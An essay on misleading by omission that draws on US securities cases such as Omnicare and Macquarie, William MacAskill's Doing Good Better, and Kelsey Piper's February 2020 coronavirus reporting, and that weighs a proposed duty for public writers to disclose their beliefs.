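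An executive's statement of opinion can be false in two ways. She may not hold the opinion, so she misstates what she believes. Or the statement may include a false factual claim, as when she says she believes the company's televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" and the company uses no such technology. Kagan added that an executive who thinks she is lying but happens to be right would not be liable, since her statement is unlikely to hurt anyone. The traditional definition of lying is stricter, because it counts as a liar anyone who, like Sartre's prisoner, says something true while believing it false.

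Kagan then turned to omissions and rejected Omnicare's argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead because it conveys only what the speaker thinks. A reasonable investor may also take an opinion to convey something about how the speaker reached it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, the statement may be sincere and still mislead, because investors would expect some meaningful legal inquiry behind it. The same is true if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government took the opposite view. If sincerity were enough, Kagan wrote, companies could escape the law on half-truths by putting "we believe" in front of nearly any conclusion.

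In the Omnicare case, Justice Kagan limited when an omission makes a company's opinion misleading. An opinion is not misleading just because the company knew, and did not disclose, some fact against it. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning him, even if he turns out to be right. Investors also have to read the opinion together with the hedges and warnings around it. Omnicare, for example, had warned that the authorities might interpret the law differently. Investors expect more care in a formal filing than in an offhand remark, and more investigation behind a precise claim than a vague one. An investor who sues has to name particular facts about what the company knew or investigated. The pension funds' strongest example was a warning from one of Omnicare's attorneys that a particular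 contract carried a "heightened risk". The Court did not decide whether leaving this out was misleading and sent the case back to the lower courts.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Omnicare had made no false statement of fact but disagreed with this account of what opinions convey. He argued that a company might believe it is obeying the law because of industry practice or advice from regulators, and that an ordinary listener does not take "we believe our conduct is lawful" to mean that lawyers have investigated. Someone who relies on an expert, in his view, also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. He thought an expert's opinion implies that she believes it, considers her basis sufficient and is not certain. Kagan had written that companies could protect themselves by giving the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it was. Scalia thought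 the words "in my estimation" already showed that an opinion was tentative.

Scalia's account works well when speaker and listener disagree about how much checking is enough, but less well when the speaker has received a specific warning and withholds it, because the listener cannot allow for a warning she has never heard of. She can infer from a phrase like "in my estimation" that there is some uncertainty, but not where it comes from.

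### How closely the missing fact must fit

Macquarie left lower courts to work out how closely an omitted fact must relate to what a company said. At oral argument, the company's lawyer suggested that the fact and the statement had to match in subject and level of detail. The investors' lawyer thought they only had to concern the same subject, broadly defined. The law firm Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit came close to the company's view in January 2026, holding that omitted facts must have "a reasonably close fit" to what the defendants disclosed. Alliance Data Systems had spun off its LoyaltyOne division, and its executives had described the new company to investors as a healthy business with long-term potential. The court dismissed the investors' claim.

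Susan Hurd and Noah Texter, securities litigators at Alston & Bird, explain in Bloomberg Government's *Moab Decision Is Securities Fraud Defendants' Surprising Boon* (2025) that judges have used Macquarie to dismiss claims that have nothing to do with Item 303. An investor may quote a company's upbeat remark and argue that undisclosed bad news made it misleading. If the bad news has too little to do with the remark, the judge may treat the claim as a pure omission claim.

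Investors still win some of these disputes. They accused Hain Celestial, a food company, of "channel stuffing", which means pushing extra goods onto distributors to make sales look better. The Second Circuit revived the suit in *Gimpel v. Hain Celestial Group, Inc* (2025). According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Second Circuit clarifies securities fraud pleading requirements for half-truths and scienter* (2025), the issue was whether Hain's statements misled investors, and the claim did not depend on the sales practices being illegal. In 2026 the same court held that a warning about a risk is not misleading simply because part of the risk has already happened, according to the law firm MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026).

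In August 2026 the First Circuit decided a case closer to the problems of public communication. The drug company Apellis was testing an eye injection for a disease that can cause blindness. It said repeatedly that in its trials there had been no cases, or no observed cases, of retinal vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels in the eye that can severely damage sight. After the drug was approved, a society of retinal specialists reported six cases among patients, and the share price fell. Investors accepted that the company's statements were literally true but argued that the trials had not been designed to find the condition. Patients were scheduled for the standard test only at the beginning, middle and end, or after a delay if they dropped out. Those who developed inflammation, a possible symptom, did not automatically get a prompt test.

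The court ruled for Apellis, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *First Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action Against Pharmaceutical Company* (2026). The trial protocols were public and the company had followed them, so investors could find out exactly when patients were tested. The judges left open the possibility that, in another case, the science could be so complex that a plain-English statement would mislead a reasonable investor despite the published documents. That possibility matters much more outside finance, because professional investors can pay someone to read a protocol, but most patients who hear that a trial found no cases will never know the protocol exists.

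### The columnist under both rules

Suppose the columnist who lives below the dam writes, "I believe the dam is safe", without mentioning the seepage or the retired engineer's warning, and her readers have the rights of investors. If she does not believe the dam is safe, both Kagan and Scalia would say she has made a false statement about her own mind. Moving her mother to higher ground would be strong evidence that she did not believe it.

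The case is harder if she believes, on balance, that the dam will hold but keeps a serious doubt to herself. On Kagan's reasoning, the answer depends on what the six inspections covered. If the inspectors examined the whole dam, the engineer resembles the junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues outvoted, and she can probably leave out his warning. If they examined only the gates, the engineer is the only person who has given her an informed view of the wall, and leaving out his warning is more like ignoring a company lawyer's advice. Scalia might excuse her in both cases, provided she thought her grounds were good enough. Under Kagan's approach, she could avoid the problem by adding a sentence: "I have seen water at the foot of the wall, and an engineer told me that can be a warning sign."

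Under Macquarie, readers could not sue over her silence in the columns where she gives no opinion, such as the one on the school budget. They might have a claim over the sentence about the six inspections, because it omits a closely related fact, that the inspections covered only the gates. Her own fear is less closely related to that sentence. A court following the Sixth Circuit could well decide that a sentence about inspection results does not mislead anyone about the writer's private views.

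### What carries over to public speech

Much of Omnicare is about how people understand one another, and little of that depends on finance. Kagan drew on the ordinary law of misrepresentation, including an 1884 English case about a property sale. One of the judges in that case held that when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. A columnist who has talked to an engineer is in the same position relative to readers who have not. The reasonable-reader test, a proposal for public writers, raises a similar question about books and articles.

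Macquarie carries over less well to general honesty norms, because the Court was interpreting the words of one rule. Parents who find an empty cake tin would not think their son honest just because he kept quiet. The Court held only that investors could not use this rule against silence alone, and did not say that the company had been honest.

A statute's wording can also protect someone whose statement is misleading but true. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. After the bank failed, he disputed a bill for the full debt plus interest, saying that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him of making false statements to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency collecting the loans. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the appeals court's ruling against him, because the law he was charged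 under mentions only "false" statements and a misleading statement can be true. At the hearing, the government had agreed that a surgeon misleads a patient by truthfully saying "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" if 99 of the patients died. The justices left the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words were false in context. Thompson conceded that they would have been false if he had been asked whether he had borrowed $269,000, roughly the amount on the bill.

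Securities law also depends on financial loss and proof. An investor who bought shares before a 41% fall can show a court how much she lost and which document she relied on. People who stay in their homes because of a column may lose far more, but would struggle to show that the column was the reason. Courts also need limits that keep people from suing over every opinion that proves wrong. A reader deciding whether to trust a columnist again does not need those limits and can consider evidence that no court would accept.

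In the United States, the First Amendment protects most public commentary, including much that is false, though fraud and defamation are among the exceptions. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. A general law requiring columnists to disclose their private doubts would be very unlikely to survive, and officials could use it to punish critics for what they left out. But Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person", so being a journalist is not in itself a defence. If a listed company owned the dam, and the columnist called it safe to keep the share price up while she sold her own shares, investors or the SEC might have a case against her. Neighbours who read the same column to decide whether to move would have no claim under the rule.

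## "Doing Good Better" and the proposal that public intellectuals say what they believe

Securities rules don't cover a book about charity, so if its author owes readers more than true statements, that duty has to come from what they can reasonably expect of him. *Doing Good Better* is one test of this idea. The philosopher William MacAskill published it in 2015 to introduce the public to effective altruism, a movement he helped found whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In 2022, he told an interviewer that the book had not fully represented what he and his colleagues thought when he wrote it.

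### What the book covered and what its author said later

Giving What We Can, a charity MacAskill co-founded, reviewed his book *Doing Good Better* (2015). The review lists five questions he wants readers to ask before they choose a charity, career or cause: how many people benefit and by how much, whether something else would do more good, whether others are neglecting the area, what would happen without the reader's help, and how likely and how valuable success would be. He estimates that paying for bed nets against malaria does 500 times as much good as treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with HIV.

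Besides poverty, MacAskill compares criminal justice reform in the United States, international labour mobility, factory farming, climate change and global catastrophic risks, judging each by its scale, how neglected it is and how much progress is possible. In her *London Review of Books* review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), Amia Srinivasan picks out his advice that people who care about animal welfare should give up eggs before beef, because caged hens live worse lives than beef cattle and the average American diet uses more hens than cattle.

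In August 2022 MacAskill appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he also co-founded, to discuss his new book on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The host, Rob Wiblin, said that *Doing Good Better* had played down longtermism. MacAskill replied that "the most accurate book" about his and his colleagues' thinking would have been broader. He had wanted much more on animals, but his publishers disliked the idea and worried about making the book too weird. He had also considered writing more on existential risks, meaning catastrophes that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He decided against it because the book would have become too diffuse and it was unclear what he could tell readers to do about them. He said that in 2014 he would have presented global health, animal welfare and existential risk "on an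 even playing field".

So the publishers' resistance mainly explains the shortage of material on animals, while MacAskill himself chose, in part, to limit the material on existential risk. He was also not hiding a settled belief in longtermism. When he first heard, in 2009, that existential risks might matter more than global health, he thought the idea was "crackpot". He came to accept it over several years and decided to focus on those risks in 2017. What he said in the interview supports only the conclusion that he ranked the three causes about equally while writing the book, not the suggestion by some critics that he privately ranked animals above poverty.

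The critics object more to MacAskill's delay in acknowledging what *Doing Good Better* left out than to the omissions themselves. Books usually lag a little behind their authors' thinking, and publishers have opinions about what sells. But for seven years MacAskill apparently did not publicly mention the gap between the book and his views, though he wrote dozens of forum posts and academic papers in that time. People who searched for an earlier statement found none, though they may have missed one. They guess that it never occurred to him that he might owe his readers a correction.

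### The reasonable-reader test

These critics propose that public intellectuals tell their audiences what they think and what convinced them. They apply the same standard to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who warned her family about the coronavirus before she warned her readers, and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who emphasized reasons other than the ones that mainly persuaded him. They believe that such omissions are common and that writers see them as a proper part of the job. Their evidence for this is thin, because they have only three main cases, all of which they learned about from the writers themselves, and such a sample would miss more secretive writers.

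At least one advocate of the proposal first called the habit "lying by omission" but dropped the phrase because the writers had believed every sentence they published. The complaint is that writers can do this and still give readers the wrong idea of what they think.

A writer can check whether a piece is misleading by applying the *reasonable-reader test*. She asks what a reasonable reader would conclude from it about the world and about her own beliefs. If she could foresee that such a reader would form a false belief about either, the piece is misleading, whatever she intended. Barber's category of dishonest communication depends on intention, and nothing suggests that MacAskill intended to mislead anyone. But he could fail the reasonable-reader test just by not thinking about what readers would assume.

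For *Doing Good Better*, the part of the test about the world gives no clear answer, because effective altruists disagree about which cause is best and a reader who concludes that it is global poverty may be right. The part about the author is easier to apply. A reader would naturally assume that the book presents MacAskill's own view of effective altruism and gives each cause roughly the space he thought it deserved. The book's web page encourages this assumption by introducing him as a co-founder of the movement and quoting Steven Pinker, who calls the book the movement's "definitive guide". The page's sample questions are about charities, cosmetic surgeons and sweatshops.

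At least one careful reader seems to have drawn that conclusion. Srinivasan, a philosopher, described a 2015 conference of effective altruists in California where, according to a journalist who attended, talk of existential risk dominated much of the programme. She contrasted this with the issues "closest to MacAskill's heart", which she listed as cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice. MacAskill later said he would have ranked existential risk and animals equally with poverty. She may have been thinking of his charities as well as his book, and he may have felt more warmly about poverty than about the other two. But she knew the movement well enough to describe its internal disagreements, and an ordinary reader was unlikely to guess his views better than she did.

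Advocates of the proposal argue that readers cannot correct for an author's omissions themselves. Readers do not know what the author has left out, so nothing prompts them to look it up. Someone who finishes a chapter on malaria nets will not wonder what MacAskill thinks about the far future if they have never come across the idea that it might matter more than anything else. Readers also do not know what standard the author is writing to. He may be playing devil's advocate, or printing only what he could defend against any critic, but unless he tells them, they will assume he is saying what he thinks.

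Readers also have reason to want the author's own judgement. Even a generalist who has spent a week on a subject usually knows far more about it than his readers do, and they can find the consensus elsewhere. If he believes something important that few people have heard of, his book may be their only chance to come across it. If he leaves it out, hoping that someone bolder will mention it, he is relying on someone else to do his job. This last argument is about usefulness more than honesty, so it can support a duty to speak even where silence would not mislead anyone.

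### Disclosing the filter or disclosing the belief

Advocates say that authors can be candid and still pursue their other aims by telling readers what they are doing. An author can label a claim as a hunch, give a probability, or report the official view and add that his own is different. He can also use arguments that did not persuade him. An atheist may put a theological argument to believers, as long as he mentions that his own reasons are different. Advocates think these disclosures might make a piece 2% longer. They also have to appear where people will read them, not in chapter 43 of a thousand-page book.

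MacAskill had to keep his publisher happy and may not have been free to complain about the cuts in a preface. But he could have published an article on his website about the material he had no room for, or printed a link to it at the end of the book.

The proposal combines two duties, one much more demanding than the other. The weaker duty applies when communicators choose what to tell an audience by a standard the audience would not expect, and a reasonable reader would therefore form a false belief about the subject or the communicators' views. They must then disclose the standard, but need not reveal what they left out because of it.

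In its strong form, the proposal is that public intellectuals have a duty to disclose any action-relevant belief they hold about the subject they are addressing, especially if they are acting on it themselves. They should also say how confident they are and why. The duty applies even if the belief falls short of the standard they usually require before publishing something.

MacAskill could have satisfied the weak form by writing, "I have concentrated on the causes that are easiest to explain to newcomers, and the space I give each one does not reflect how important I think it is." Under the strong form, he would have said that he took animal welfare and existential risk as seriously as global poverty, and explained why. The columnist who lives below the dam could satisfy the weak form by writing, "I am reporting what the inspectors found and leaving out worries that I can't substantiate."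 The strong form would require her to publish her one-in-ten estimate and her reasons for it.

A notice about the filter helps only if it is specific. The columnist could truthfully write that she covers only official inspections even if she had never seen any water, so that notice would give readers no reason to suspect that she was worried. Saying that she leaves out "worries that I can't substantiate" at least tells them that she has some. They can then ask what the worries are, and advocates of the proposal hope that authors will often answer. An author who refuses is openly withholding information, like Grice's speaker who says that his lips are sealed.

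The weak form seems enough for *Doing Good Better*. Readers who know that the space it gives each cause is not a ranking can look up the other causes, and they lose little if they do so a month later. The weak form is not enough for the dam, because neighbours who learn that the columnist has undisclosed worries still can't tell whether to move. The case for the strong form gets better as the danger becomes more urgent and harder for readers to find out about themselves.

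MacAskill came close to the strong form on another subject in the same 2022 interview. Wiblin asked why he called the long-term future only one key priority and not the overwhelming one. MacAskill said that strong longtermism, his term for the view that it is the most important priority, makes no practical difference while society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on future generations. He was also less confident in that view and "less happy to stand up in public and defend" it. Listeners learned that he had chosen the milder claim, what the stronger one was, and how he felt about it.

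Another author gave readers of a book a tactical reason for talking about poverty first. The book says that helping the global poor is more likely than reducing existential risk to draw people towards effective altruism. In an interview published by Animal Charity Evaluators, the interviewer quoted this passage, took it to mean that poverty should be the movement's public face, and asked whether poverty should then take precedence over animals too. The author thought not, because existential risk is an unusually abstract concern.

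### Limited scope, deference and lost audiences

Critics of the proposal point out that an author may limit a book to one subject. Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* does not discuss animal liberation, and his *Animal Liberation* says little about the duty to save people from starving. If a reader of either work concludes that Singer does not care about the other subject, that is the reader's mistake. MacAskill has also written publicly about his other priorities since 2015.

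This is a good defence of Singer, whose titles tell readers how narrow each work is. It works less well for *Doing Good Better*, which is about how to do the most good and includes advice on choosing a cause. Readers can fairly expect an author who compares causes to give each the weight he thinks it deserves. But MacAskill did include factory farming and global catastrophic risks in his comparison, so curious readers knew what else to look into. At worst, the book is mildly selective in its emphasis.

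A different worry is that some people would take MacAskill too seriously, since many effective altruists already defer to him. If he gave passing opinions on a weekly podcast, for example about whether lobsters matter morally, a few devoted listeners might adopt every one. But the strong form covers only action-relevant beliefs on the subject he is addressing, so it doesn't require him to share passing opinions. Silence doesn't prevent deference either, because the same people will defer to his book. In 2015 they were deferring to an order of priorities that his publishers had helped to set. An author who withholds a belief for fear of how people will react also has to predict their reactions, which few authors can do reliably. If he misleads readers because of a wrong prediction, he is responsible for the result.

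Frank people may also lose their audience. Opponents of a public figure circulate his worst remarks, and most people who see them will never read the rest of his work. If candid writers lose their readers and jobs this way, more cautious and less scrupulous writers will take their place. MacAskill's publishers seem to have had a similar fear about sales. Srinivasan calls his cheerful patter "calculated for maximal effect" but does not deny that it works, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Judging by her scorn for the conference, a long chapter on existential risk might have put her off.

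Authors and publishers can, however, misjudge what readers will accept. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had attended the seminars that led to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. He would have expected it then to sell one or two thousand copies, but it sold 200,000. This is one success, and strange books that failed are easily forgotten, but it shows how wrong an insider can be. Staying quiet to keep an audience is also useful only if the author eventually speaks, and years of caution may make it harder to notice when to do so.

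The danger of losing an audience is mainly an objection to the strong form of the proposal. MacAskill would have lost very few readers by adding one sentence explaining that the chapters are not a ranking. Advocates also accept an exception for real persecution. A person with a mob at her door may lie to save herself, but should say so afterwards if it becomes safe.

A writer could try to deal with all this by posting a general notice that his claims are meant to improve public discussion and are not a complete account of his beliefs. But people who pick up his book in a shop will never see the notice. It would also probably be untrue, since writers more often leave things out because it is easier or safer than because they have calculated what public discussion needs. He could admit this and add that he sometimes omits claims that are risky, unpopular or slow to explain, but almost any writer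 could say the same, so readers would learn nothing about his book in particular.

### Sincere beliefs and well-founded ones

Other objections concern the quality of speakers' beliefs. In *When liars are considered honest* (2024), Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues note that fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump during his first presidency, yet 75% of Republicans in an April 2018 poll considered him honest. They suggest that people use two conceptions of honesty. In *fact-speaking*, an honest person tries to describe the world accurately, while in *belief-speaking*, he sincerely says what is on his mind. A politician who wrongly but sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism, and says so, is honest only in the second sense.

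To see how politicians use the two styles, the team analysed four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. They scored each tweet by how close its meaning was to words typical of each style, such as "feel", "guess" and "suppose" for belief-speaking and "analyze", "evidence" and "evaluate" for fact-speaking. They used NewsGuard's ratings out of 100 to measure how trustworthy the linked news sites were. Both styles became more common in both parties after Trump's election in 2016. More fact-speaking went with better sources in both parties. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a 12.8-point drop in source quality, but there was no such relationship among Democrats.

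These are correlations, and the difference between the parties suggests that talking about one's beliefs does not by itself lead people to bad sources. The scores are also a poor measure of candour. Careful writers use "I guess" and "I suppose" to mark a hunch, so this method may give them high scores for belief-speaking, alongside people who trust their gut. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that healthy political debate needs both styles, because values are not a matter of fact alone. They also leave open whether voters tolerate falsehoods because they value sincerity. If voters do, audiences may stop checking whether the beliefs of public intellectuals are true once those intellectuals have won trust by stating them. Candour gives readers some protection against this, because it also requires speakers to state their reasons and how confident they are.

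The philosopher Rebecca Brown's *Epistemic Diligence and Honesty* raises a related problem for Christian Miller's definition of honesty as reliably not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. In her example, a patient asks a doctor about an exercise therapy for low mood. The doctor vaguely remembers a fairly positive tweet about it and replies that it is supposed to be good. She has made herself seem better informed than she is, because patients expect a doctor's recommendation to rest on more than a tweet. Yet she is not lying, because she thinks the therapy will probably help, and she is not indifferent to the truth, because she would tell him if she knew it. Justice Kagan's company that never consulted a lawyer also makes itself seem better informed than it is.

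Brown considers two remedies. The doctor could add that her opinion comes from a tweet and that she knows little about the therapy. Or honesty, at least as a virtue, could require *epistemic diligence*, which means taking enough care over one's beliefs to be justified in holding them. Brown favours diligence because honesty is valuable for helping people form true beliefs, and sharing carelessly formed beliefs doesn't do that. She adds that experts who openly admit they haven't done the work may avoid the charge of dishonesty, but they give up their standing as experts.

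Her first suggestion, the caveat, supports the advocates of candour, who recommend much the same remedy. Her second is a warning about the strong form, which could lead writers to publish every rumour with a probability attached. During the pandemic, well-known commentators sincerely announced that the virus would disappear in warm weather. A duty to disclose beliefs should therefore come with a duty to check them first, and the amount of checking should depend on the author's claim to expertise and how many people may act on what she says.

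How much this excuses MacAskill depends on the subject. In 2014 he could not find much for readers to do about existential risk, and he still had doubts about the case for putting it first. His publishers cut the material on animals for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The columnist could satisfy Brown by asking the county's engineers about the seepage before she writes. If they don't reply for a month, she has to choose between publishing a poorly checked worry and leaving her neighbours unaware of it. Because she has acted on the worry herself, she has reason to publish it and explain its limits clearly.

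### Earlier rules about integrity and silence

Effective altruists, and the overlapping group who write on the forum LessWrong, had been proposing rules about honesty for years. In 2019 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, defined honesty as a commitment not to say direct falsehoods and distinguished it from integrity. Integrity also requires people to say what rings true to them, even if something else would be easier to defend, to act on what they believe, and to let others know what they believe. Integrity in this sense is at least as demanding as the strong form. By these definitions, *Doing Good Better* was honest but lacked some integrity. The columnist has acted on her belief but kept it from her readers, so she meets only half of the standard for integrity.

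Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was more concerned with lies in his 2018 post *Meta-Honesty*. He thought that a rule against ever saying anything false was too strict for emergencies, such as hiding refugees from the Gestapo, and that careful wording was a poor substitute for honesty. His rule is not to lie where a normal, highly honest person would not, and, if asked, to be completely honest about when you would lie or mislead. Like the weak form, this rule requires disclosing the policy but not the secret, though only when someone asks. MacAskill gave a frank answer when Wiblin raised the subject, but few readers of the book would have known there was anything to ask.

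In *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote for people who judge actions by their results and may therefore be tempted to deceive for a good cause. He recommends choosing the action with the best consequences, while pretending that your choice will let everyone know you are the kind of person who makes it. An author following this rule would imagine readers who know that he lets publishers cut causes that sound too weird. They would have less trust in how much emphasis he gives each cause, and he would have to count that against agreeing to the cuts. He would then have little reason not to disclose the cuts, because he would already have taken the lost trust into account. The rule might still allow him to withhold a belief if readers would approve of his reasons.

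Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, considered the case for keeping quiet in *Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning* (2017). The title refers to Andrey Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician who avoided open conflict with the regime and created a space where his students could do good mathematics. Alexander imagines a government that makes it compulsory to believe that lightning comes after thunder. Curious people keep noticing that this seemingly harmless belief is false, and those who say so lose their careers. He sympathizes with people who stay silent in such a place and warn others privately, though much of the essay is about the harm the silence does.

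An older argument for silence does not depend on fear. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Private Wisdom and Public Rhetoric* describes the political philosopher Leo Strauss's view that a thinker's main public duty is to do no harm. On this view, a thinker who disagrees with his society's political and religious conventions should keep his objections private for the sake of stability. Neither this argument nor the one from fear does much to justify what *Doing Good Better* leaves out. MacAskill's publishers could make it harder for him to sell books but could not ruin his life, and a longer chapter on hens would not have threatened society's stability.

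MacAskill (2025) has since urged the movement, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, to value brave, honest discussion over what he calls a "PR mentality". A reply on LessWrong, *Variously Effective Altruism*, agrees with the criticism and argues that the movement had in many ways adopted that mentality years before. The bookseller Foyles dates the tenth-anniversary edition of *Doing Good Better* to 15 January 2026. On Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, MacAskill said that he had updated its statistics and added a foreword that responds to objections and looks back over the decade. He could disclose the filter in a foreword like that with a sentence or two about what he had wanted to include in 2015 and why he left it out.

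## A journalist's coronavirus preparations in February 2020

Kelsey Piper, who was covering the coronavirus for the American news site Vox, warned her family before she warned her readers. People who might have stocked up before the virus reached them had only a few weeks to do so, whereas readers of *Doing Good Better* lost little by waiting until 2022 to learn how its author ranked his causes.

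### What Vox and Piper told readers

By late January 2020 the Chinese government had locked down Wuhan, where the outbreak began, and some well-known American doctors were telling reporters that the virus was no great threat to the United States. On 24 January KFF Health News quoted William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, who called the virus "a blip on the horizon" compared with flu and said, "The risk is trivial." KFF Health News later revisited his comments in an article about how health experts had underestimated the virus. On 31 January Vox tweeted answers to questions readers might have, including "No" to "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic?", according to TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well*.

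Piper's Vox article, *Don't scold people for worrying about the coronavirus*, came out on 6 February. China had reported 24,324 cases, 3,887 of them new that day, and she warned that the true figures might be higher because Wuhan's overwhelmed hospitals could test only the sickest patients. She did not know whether China would contain the outbreak, or whether countries with weak health systems would spot their first cases in time. If neither happened, she thought deaths could reach the tens of thousands. She concluded that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play". She also criticized people who told the public there was nothing to worry about, and quoted the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who wanted officials and reporters to stress that things would probably get worse.

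By 2 March, Piper had published a second article, urging readers to buy food and other essentials. Scott Alexander recommended it that day in *Coronavirus* (2020), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Later that month Piper wrote on Twitter that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. The podcast Rationally Speaking (2021), which interviewed her about what she had got wrong, lists a "mea culpa" thread of hers from March 2020.

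She admitted that she told her family before her readers, and she came to think the delay was wrong. Her admission doesn't establish when she told her family, and the charge against her depends on that. If she had already told them to prepare by 6 February, her article that day made her seem calmer than she was. If she told them a week or two later, the article was frank when it was published, but she was slow to follow it up. The two articles were at most 25 days apart. The advocates of candour who criticize her lean towards the first reading, because they describe her as making fairly intense preparations while she stressed uncertainty in print. Neither reading makes her a liar, since she could sincerely think a nightmare pandemic unlikely and still prepare for one.

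In her thread, Piper told readers what she had misjudged, but Vox handled its own mistake differently. On 24 March, when more than 600 people had died in the United States, it deleted the January tweet and explained that the tweet "no longer reflects the current reality of the coronavirus story". An opinion writer at the conservative Washington Examiner objected that reality had not changed, because a pandemic was already on its way in January. He had a political quarrel with Vox, but he was right about the wording. "No longer" suggests that the answer "No" had once been accurate, when it had only been what people at Vox believed.

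### Praise in April, criticism later

In April 2020 Alexander held Piper up as a model in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. He thought critics were wrong to blame the press for failing to predict the pandemic, because predicting it in mid-February was very hard and the best forecasters had missed it. On 20 February the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked out for their accuracy, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the total did exceed 200,000. The American stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

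Alexander blamed journalists for waiting for proof and treating "nobody has shown this will be a disaster" as if it meant "this will not be a disaster". Piper had not made that mistake. Her remark about a nightmare pandemic was wrong as a prediction, but he thought her advice was exactly right. She had told institutions to prepare for the worst case and stop telling people not to panic, and she had told individuals to start buying supplies. He mentioned that he had singled her out because he knew her personally, through an online forum on probabilistic reasoning.

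Piper's later critics think a reasonable reader of her article would have assumed that she was not preparing for a serious pandemic herself. They admire her and concede that the article was far better than what other journalists were writing. Some people who share their general view think her lapse was milder than MacAskill's, because she was covering a fast-moving story while he was describing his life's work.

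The charge that she misled readers, in the strict sense, is weak. The article did not give a false picture of the virus, and its defense of people who worried did not suggest that she had made no preparations herself. Sandman, the expert she quoted, was also on the worriers' side, and had written on 31 January that buying masks early was "provident, not panicky". The stronger complaint is that she withheld her own decision to prepare. Readers learned that a disaster was "still in play", which could mean a chance of 2% or 40%, but not that a well-informed person had looked at the same facts and decided to act.

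Alexander's timing was similar. He began preparing half-heartedly in mid-February, and in early March he advised his readers to prepare. He gives both dates when he grades his performance a B-minus, but doesn't mention the two-week gap.

An early warning would have been much more useful than a late one. A reader of *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), a blog essay urging people to take the virus seriously, later reviewed the *New York Times*'s coverage from that month. The newspaper ran 85 articles mentioning the virus in the first week of February, but the reader thought only two had mattered much in hindsight. Between 23 and 27 February it ran 108, including advice on how to protect a family. In the same week, MIT Technology Review published a guide to preparing and reported that Hawaii's health department wanted residents to keep two weeks of emergency supplies. Piper's readers could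 have found advice like hers in very few places on 6 February, but in several by the time Alexander linked to it.

That day Sandman posted an email he had written to a journalist on 25 January, much of it about how to reassure Americans who were overreacting. He added a note saying that he now thought it far more important to prepare the public for illness and disruption, and that he might now be the one overreacting (Sandman, 2020, *Wuhan Coronavirus*). He needed only a few lines to disclose his change of mind and his doubt about it.

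### Preparing for something unlikely

It may seem inconsistent to call a disaster unlikely and prepare for it anyway. Suppose that supplies for a pandemic cost a household $100, and that having them would be worth $2,000 if a pandemic came, counting the value of staying out of crowded shops. If the chance of a pandemic is 10%, the expected benefit is

0.10 × $2,000 = $200,

which is twice the cost. Nine times out of ten the household will have spent $100 for nothing, and buying the supplies is still the better bet. It stays the better bet as long as the chance is above $100 ÷ $2,000, or 5%.

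That threshold depends on the household. Most of the supplies are food, so a family that will eat $80 worth of them anyway risks only $20, and should buy them if the chance is above 1%. For an elderly couple with weak lungs, the benefit might be $10,000, which also lowers the threshold to 1%. A journalist cannot do this calculation for every household, but she can give them all an estimate of the chance.

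"Don't panic" gives no probability, so readers cannot tell a 10% chance from one in a thousand. "It's coming" implies a probability close to 100%. If the true chance is 10%, a reader who believed it would pay up to $2,000 for supplies that are worth $200 to her, and might take drastic steps that a 10% chance would not justify, such as selling all her shares. Piper could have written something like: "I think there is about a 10% chance of a severe pandemic. I have bought two weeks of food and told my family to do the same, because it is cheap. Health agencies are not recommending this yet." The 10% figure is invented, since her admission does not include one.

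Alexander makes the same point about headlines. If reporters thought the chance of catastrophe was 10%, he asks, why didn't they write headlines warning of a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and shut people in their homes for months? Reporters said they had only relayed expert opinion. He accepts this, because he doubts that journalists should often overrule experts, but he thinks they should have asked the experts how confident they were.

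He also has a little evidence that people can give similar probabilities and still act differently. He once surveyed users of the forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for it in advance, put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in signing up put it at 15%. He concludes that the frequent users were better at making decisions based on small chances, though they may have wanted a second life more or minded the cost less.

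Some writers did publish probabilities. Greenberg (2020), in *Coronavirus*, published on the website Clearer Thinking on 25 February, told readers that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not recommend specific preparations, but suggested that they consider some anyway. He cited an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 50% chance that at least 6.3 million people would catch the virus by the end of the year. The estimate was much too low, as countries had confirmed more than 80 million cases by then. Readers who bought food because of it were still glad they had, because buying food made sense across a wide range of forecasts.

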